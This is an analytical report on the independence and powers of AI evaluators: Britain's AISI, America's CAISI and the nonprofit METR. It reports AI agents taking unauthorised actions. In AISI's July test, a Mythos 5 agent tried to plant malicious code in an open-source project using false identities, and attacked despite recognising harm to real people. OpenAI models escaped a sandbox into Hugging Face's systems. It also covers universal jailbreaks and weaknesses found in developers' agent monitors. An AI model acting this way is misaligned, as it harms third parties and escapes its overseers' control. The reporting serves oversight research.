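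AISI tells developers about the weaknesses it finds so they can fix them before many people use the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, say AISI's pre-deployment tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI tells the public less, and usually later. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. AISI also publishes research papers and gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, which several other national institutes have adopted.

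AISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the developers of closed models stopped cooperating, AISI could still study the risks of open-weight models, but its knowledge of the most dangerous cyber capabilities would be some months out of date. It could also test closed models after they went on sale, as it did in April 2024, though probably with the filters on.

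### Closeness to the developers

AISI is exposed to the cultural capture that Kwak described, and many of its staff could earn more at the companies whose models they test. Its most valuable asset is its access to those models, which the companies can withdraw. It is not a regulator, and it lists "Working with AI developers to ensure responsible development" among its aims. A body with these incentives might soften its findings or keep quiet about a company that had let it down.

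AISI's published work does not fit that description well. The trends report found that testers could get round the safeguards of every system AISI had tested, and that protection varied between companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Those findings were unflattering to the developers, but the report also praised the companies' progress, noting that AISI's testers were taking much longer than before to find a universal jailbreak.

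Better evidence comes from an accident in AISI's own tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

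AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped the tests within about an hour and published an account in early August. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the sandbox. It had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, badly written instructions had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route.

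AISI could hardly have kept the episode secret, since it had to ask GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users the agent had contacted. But it could have said much less than it did. It named both companies' models, reported how many actions each had taken, listed its own mistakes and announced that METR would carry out an independent review. METR is outside government, but it works with the same developers and belongs to the same small professional world, so its review is a better check on AISI's engineering than on its outlook.

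Outside experts disagreed about how badly AISI had behaved. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, agreed that AISI should have monitored the test, but he thought the experiment was reasonable science and that AISI was right to disclose the incident. AISI declined the magazine's interview requests, and the government did not make its staff available, so reporters had to rely on the written account.

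### The withheld models

In June the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could bypass the models' safeguards. It lifted the ban in time for AISI to use Mythos 5 in its July tests. CNBC then reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could have early access to frontier models, which developers had previously decided themselves. The White House called the scheme voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

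On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences with relaxed safeguards, and gave access only to approved partners, which did not include AISI. That same week AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, which OpenAI released on 3 September. By 9 September the press had picked up a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

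*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) states that Anthropic "declined" to submit the model to AISI, implying that the company refused of its own accord. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access, but Anthropic may not have made that choice on its own. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". Politico later reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying with a White House request. That explanation fits the announcement better than a quarrel with AISI does, although Anthropic declined to comment and could in principle have refused the request.

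On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations the same day. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the White House did not respond to either news organisation.

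In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) treated this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The evidence for a second refusal is weaker, because Opus 5.5 was already out when Politico published its story, and neither company had said whether AISI had tested its new models before release.

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners, and it wanted the first look "because they're American companies". The security argument has some force, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and officials may want time to repair their own systems. But AISI is an odd body to exclude, since it belongs to an allied government and has a record of reporting flaws so that developers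 can fix them. Withholding a model from AISI also has no security benefit once the model is on general sale.

The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the surprise in Britain and with Narayan's evidence in July. Both accounts could be accurate if American agencies had always tested first but had previously finished in time for AISI to test each model before release.

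On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and the administration gave no public reason. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain, which was preparing to push for tougher AI security and for international regulation.

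Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The White House must have made its request before 24 September, and by 11 October Anthropic had been supplying Mythos 5.1 to its American partners for nearly six weeks.

The episode does not seem to have made AISI more timid. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported reversal, it published a further study of the July incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation and examined the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, but less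 prominently than Anthropic's. Anthropic did its own analysis of the incident, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

### Whether AISI should have a legal right of access

The Labour government elected in 2024 told a Commons committee that Britain needed AI legislation. It promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But it intended the statutory footing to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Such a statute would make AISI harder to abolish but would not necessarily give it a right of access to models.

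Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) appeared on 18 November. The MPs praised AISI's work but warned that a system based on goodwill cannot ensure that AISI sees new models in time, that companies report incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about safety. They listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models.

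Such a power would also protect AISI's independence by weakening the leverage developers get from controlling access to their next models. AISI seems to have resisted that pressure so far, but outsiders cannot see the findings it chose not to publish. If developers had to submit their models, AISI would have less reason to worry about how they would react to its reports, and readers would have less reason to wonder whether it had held back findings to keep its access.

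Ministers have defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law. Narayan's evidence in July relied on AISI already getting the main models, but Anthropic's next launch undermined that argument less than two months later. A better defence is that AISI could lose the cooperation it now gets if developers were compelled to take part. Developers switch off their filters for AISI and work with it on problems such as the July incident. A law would have to define what they had to provide, and they might then provide only that, with lawyers checking each request. They might also be less candid about weaknesses if they thought AISI's findings could lead to penalties. The MPs evidently saw some of this risk, since they wanted to protect voluntary cooperation as well as add powers.

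The events of September weaken this defence, because the companies' goodwill towards AISI did not help it once their own government intervened. It is also not obvious that companies would reduce their cooperation to the legal minimum if there were one, since AISI finds flaws that they would rather fix before release.

But Britain might not have obtained Mythos 5.1 by law either. The committee pointed out that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could forbid companies to sell untested models in Britain, but that would put pressure only on developers that wanted British customers, and Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations. An American company given conflicting orders by the British and American governments would probably obey the American one. A legal right would be more useful against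 a developer that withheld a model for its own commercial reasons, and against Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Even a domestic law needs a government willing to honour it, as the US nuclear safety board found.

The law would also be difficult to draft. eWeek points out that it would have to specify whether developers must submit only the underlying model or also the agents built on it, with their tools, passwords and network access. The July incident suggests that testing the model alone would miss much of the danger. After a bad result, AISI can warn the developer, ministers and the public, but a right to test would not let it restrict or halt the release. The committee listed the lack of that power as a separate gap.

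On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone able to enforce them. He argued that expert institutions matter as much as laws. AISI is a good example of such an institution, but it needs developers' consent to test their models, whereas Parliament gave the 1833 inspectors the right to enter the mills.

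Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI testers, by developing Inspect into a common standard and helping the government decide what to require of the firms it hires. They also want it to do more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done. This would give AISI work that no developer could stop. However, the government hopes the testing industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and an institute responsible for helping those firms grow might find it harder to say that their tests were poor.

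## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: leadership, publication and the White House

In September 2026, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, was the obvious agency to do the testing, but it had been weakened. Two directors had left since April, officials had told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, and the president had assigned the most sensitive testing to a classified process run by other agencies.

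### A centre without a statute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute remained. That June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The new name left out the word "safety", but FedScoop reported that the main job seemed more or less the same.

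The second renaming had even less to do with the centre's work. On 29 September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Some other agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

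Neither change needed a vote in Congress, because no statute establishes CAISI. A commerce secretary can rename, reorganise or close it by announcement. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. Some bills would have the centre license private evaluators. A law would not guarantee CAISI's survival, since the OTA had a statute and still lost its funding, but closing CAISI would then require Congress to act.

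CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The money comes from the government, so developers cannot threaten it. But the centre's duties can conflict. It evaluates models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the government and is supposed to protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad. If it found serious dangers in American models, it would give foreign governments a reason to regulate them.

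### The agreements with developers

Like AISI, CAISI has no legal right to test a model. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to major new models before and after release. They did not require anyone to make the test results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress.

On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as they do for AISI. Experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, although CAISI's official remit is to lead unclassified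 evaluations.

The public has seen little of this work. In the Biden years, the institute published a pre-deployment test it had conducted with its British counterpart. Since Lutnick's reorganisation, the model evaluations on NIST's list of publications have been of Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and several DeepSeek models, with American models included mainly for comparison. The centre has also published guidance on how to test AI systems and interpret the results.

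### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was gone within days, and accounts of his departure differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said the department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. An official would say only that it had decided "to move in a different direction". *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) says he was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

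The administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

It was reasonable to worry about Burns's independence, because CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its rivals, and a director who had just left Anthropic might favour it even without owning its shares. Recusal would have worked badly, because it would have kept him out of some of the centre's most important work. But it was no secret that Burns had come from Anthropic when the department chose him. If the Post's account is right, the White House objected to Anthropic in particular, although Burns had also worked for OpenAI. That looks more like part of a quarrel with one company than a rule about conflicts of interest. A general rule against recent employees of AI developers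 would also exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models.

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Fall resigned after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not presented it that way in April, when it introduced Fall as CAISI's next director and said he had the leadership needed to make America the world leader in evaluating frontier AI.

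NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in early November. Raman, a former engineering dean who had been at NIST only since 30 June, was therefore running both the agency and its AI centre.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, while Fall was still director. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and CISA helps protect civilian ones. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count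 as a "covered frontier model".

NIST has only a consulting role in designing the process, and the order does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST about the threshold. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI kept its work on biological and chemical weapons.

Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask whether a model they are building is covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose the partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence.

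An earlier draft of the order gave government testers 90 days with a new model. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis by a legal policy institute, cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to hold back the order in May. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period had been cut to 30 days. He may therefore have helped decide the length of the testing period after he had left the AI post.

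Developers can decline to take part, and the order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service warned that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow or the review too short to find the risks. The order also does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers have finished, or if they and the developer disagree about a danger.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the more basic criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centres as assessors, including one run by MITRE, which also manages JASON. These centres already have secure facilities, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on developers'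 money. However, they rely on the Pentagon, which twice nearly ended JASON by withdrawing its contract. They would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting a sponsor that wanted a particular answer.

Liu also objects that there are no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice was important by July because, according to The Next Web, the companies on Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access lists needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle.

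### The halt to published evaluations

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The order did not require a pause. CAISI could continue testing and share its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

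OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. Companies rarely ask the government to strengthen the body that tests their products. OpenAI may think the centre does good work, which its own engineers are well placed to judge. It may also prefer a small, voluntary technical body to an intelligence agency or a regulator that can refuse a licence. Either way, support from a company it tests does not show that CAISI is independent.

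On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology, but he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

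CAISI was publishing model evaluations again within a month, although there is no evidence that the letter was the reason. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged the Chinese open-weight model's overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released about six months before it, and its cyber abilities similar to those of an Anthropic model released about four months before it. These gaps are close to AISI's estimate for recent Chinese models.

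Six days later, CAISI and AISI published the results of a joint test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part, testers gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measured how far it got in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any program on the target machine, whereas the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

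In another test, each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so the scores do not show how the models would do against a company that has them.

CAISI published an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, after the model's release in August. Later in the year, according to NIST, it published advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. CAISI thus continued to report on Chinese models and on methods, so the Associated Press's description of a centre that "has stopped publishing its research" was too sweeping. It did not resume full public reports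 on American models, but it had published few of those before the halt.

### The case for secrecy

The security argument for withholding results is serious. Attackers can learn from a detailed report which model to use and what to try. CAISI often tests models without their normal safeguards, sometimes before release, so its reports may describe abilities that defenders have not had time to prepare for. Some of the best tests may also require classified knowledge, such as how foreign hackers work, and agencies would not share it with testers who planned to publish. In June, according to Gizmodo, officials were worried about attackers using models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

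This is a good argument for withholding methods, prompts and unrepaired flaws, but a weaker one for withholding conclusions. The Kimi K3 report gave scores without explaining how to repeat the attacks. It even gave average scores for the best American models with their safeguards off, probably the most alarming information in it, but its text did not name the models. Leaving out the names may stop attackers from picking the most useful model. It also spares developers an unflattering comparison with their competitors. Readers can't tell which purpose mattered more.

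Publishing mainly on foreign models also gives readers reason to wonder what the centre found in American ones, since they see it criticise only the country's rivals. There was little to gain from keeping the Chinese results secret, because those models were open-weight, or about to be, and anyone could test them. Classification makes it hard for outside experts to check the domestic findings. They need a clearance to see the evidence, and the government can withdraw it, as it did with Oppenheimer. Some security risk also remains despite the secrecy. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

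### The September accord

On 29 September, the day he signed the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" to check that the controls worked, and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

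Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little unfair, since an outside audit is more than self-policing, and the text left open the possibility that the steps might one day become law. Several of the companies were competitors, so a shared promise made it easier for each to accept checks, because its rivals would face them too.

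But the auditors report to committees of the companies' own directors, who have a duty to shareholders as well as an interest in safety. By November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. CAISI would have been a natural choice, since it already had agreements with four of the companies and staff who understood the tests. Trump instead talked of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", and on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force.

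### Closer to the president

In about April, the month Burns was removed, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISI jointly with him. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made decisions on AI (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)).

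One such problem arose on 12 June, when the Commerce Department's export control bureau imposed the temporary ban on foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ten days earlier, the executive order had limited the department to a consulting role in the new testing process. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip about a weakness in the models' safeguards. A tester in regular contact with senior officials might have been able to check the claim before the bureau acted.

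In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that some people welcomed this because it could give the tiny centre more prominence and perhaps more money. PSAC's history gives this argument some support. It gained real influence after Eisenhower moved it into the White House, but lost that influence when later presidents stopped listening.

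AISI also shows that a testing body can be close to a head of government and still publish unflattering results. Its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser. CAISI is in a more difficult position. Its staff were to report to two officials, one of whom had helped stop its public reports in June and whose office had asked developers to keep their new models from AISI. Extra funding was only a possibility. Critics worried that officials might change or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry, which had direct access to the president. No one has reported a case of this, but it would be hard to detect without published results on American models.

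The informality is itself a problem. If CAISI's staff formally work for NIST but take direction from the White House, members of Congress may not know whom to question about a finding that changed or disappeared. Moving the officials could also affect public access to their records. The court in *Soucie v. David* treated the old White House science office as an agency because it did more than advise the president, and courts might apply the same test to a new arrangement. A written agreement could specify who may see a draft evaluation, who may change it and who decides whether to publish it.

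### The science council's report on risk

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said instead that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from PCAST, the council of scientists and executives that advises him. PCAST can draw on a wider range of experience than a testing centre, and it could look at risks that no test measures, such as AI's effects on jobs.

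It is less independent of the White House, however, because the president picks its members and his science adviser, now Kratsios, normally chairs or co-chairs it. If CAISI's officials also report to Kratsios, he will be involved in both the government's tests and its outside advice on how to interpret the results.

Any member who runs an AI company, invests in one or sells it computer chips has a stake in the report, because a finding of serious risk could lead to regulation. Recusal would not help much, because the report affects every developer. The White House could grant waivers and publish the members' holdings with the report, much as the CDC put its vaccine advisers' disclosures online in 2025. Readers could then judge whether the members with the most to lose from a finding had shaped it.

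The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to PCAST but does not guarantee that the council will see the evidence. Members without clearances could not read the results of the classified cyber tests and might have to rely on developers' own figures for the newest American models.

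## METR: a donor-funded evaluator working inside AI companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, works inside AI companies to try to check the figures they produce. It takes no money from the companies it assesses, but it can enter their offices only when they invite it, and they can remove confidential information from its reports. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

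### Donors, tokens and governments

METR started as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is about seven times CAISI's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years. Because METR has many donors, it does not depend on a single sponsor's contract the way JASON does.

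METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does accept a large supply of free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. METR has to run models to test them, and it would be odd to make it pay for that. But it also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes them closer to a gift.

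METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Taking the person off the team would have been a stricter safeguard.

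Some of METR's money comes from governments. The European AI Office pays it for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, though this contract is a small part of its income. METR also belongs to a NIST consortium and a California cybersecurity task force, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026. AISI is both a partner and a donor, which matters because it chose METR as the independent reviewer of AISI's July testing accident.

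### From testing models to working in the offices

METR's early work was fairly informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR described its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as pilots. The companies had given METR some non-public access and computing credits, but it did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought evaluators needed.

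Some companies could also review and approve METR's reports before publication. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to the company. Sato wrote that the redactions had not changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

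In January 2025 METR argued that testing models before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. A test of the model alone shows little about which systems the developer's staff have connected it to, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. To learn that, an evaluator has to see the company's internal systems and talk to its staff.

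*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of review an embedded assessment. The outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found weaknesses.

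In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at some of the relevant data. There were so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In a separate exercise, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system, as it stood up to 21 July, and found weaknesses.

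To get this access, METR has to persuade companies that it will keep their secrets. It gives unreleased models code names such as "playful-panda" and limits information about each model to the researchers working on it. Under its policy, staff are to base any comments about AI companies only on public information and leave sweeping comparisons to official statements. These rules protect the companies, but they also make it hard for a METR researcher who thinks a published report is too gentle to explain why in public. David Nutt had more freedom to speak as chairman of Britain's drugs council. The secrets may not be entirely safe either. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

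### The Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, read the model's raw reasoning, and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered all four.

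METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which gave METR more editorial independence than its earlier agreements had. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. However, each company could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned redactions or anonymisation only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also leave silently at any point before it had approved the use of its information.

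Because companies could leave silently, readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when it saw where the assessment was heading. METR may have needed to offer this right, since no company had ever joined such an exercise and some might have refused without it. But a government reading the report could easily assume that the four participants were the only companies METR had examined.

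METR was unusually frank about how these relationships affected its work. It wrote that it relies on good relations with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

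Most editors would cut a weak and irrelevant claim, but METR was deciding which claims were weak while hoping the companies would invite it back. Bak-Coleman feared something close to this when he criticised the AI Evaluator Forum's rules. Avoiding comparisons between companies has a clearer drawback, because officials with limited time would want to know which company had the worst controls. METR stood by its conclusions and said that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

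A reader commented under METR's summary that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, but by the autumn the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly promised to host evaluators. Few organisations could do the work, so a company that fell out with METR would have struggled to replace METR.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

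Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that promise in September, in an essay calling on the industry to slow down. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see this information and publish reasoned conclusions.

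By then, METR staff had spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving governments less time to test one before the next appears. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

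METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a company that can drop a question partway through has considerable control over what an evaluator finds. METR disclosed the change, whereas the spring pilot would have let a whole company drop out without any disclosure.

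Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

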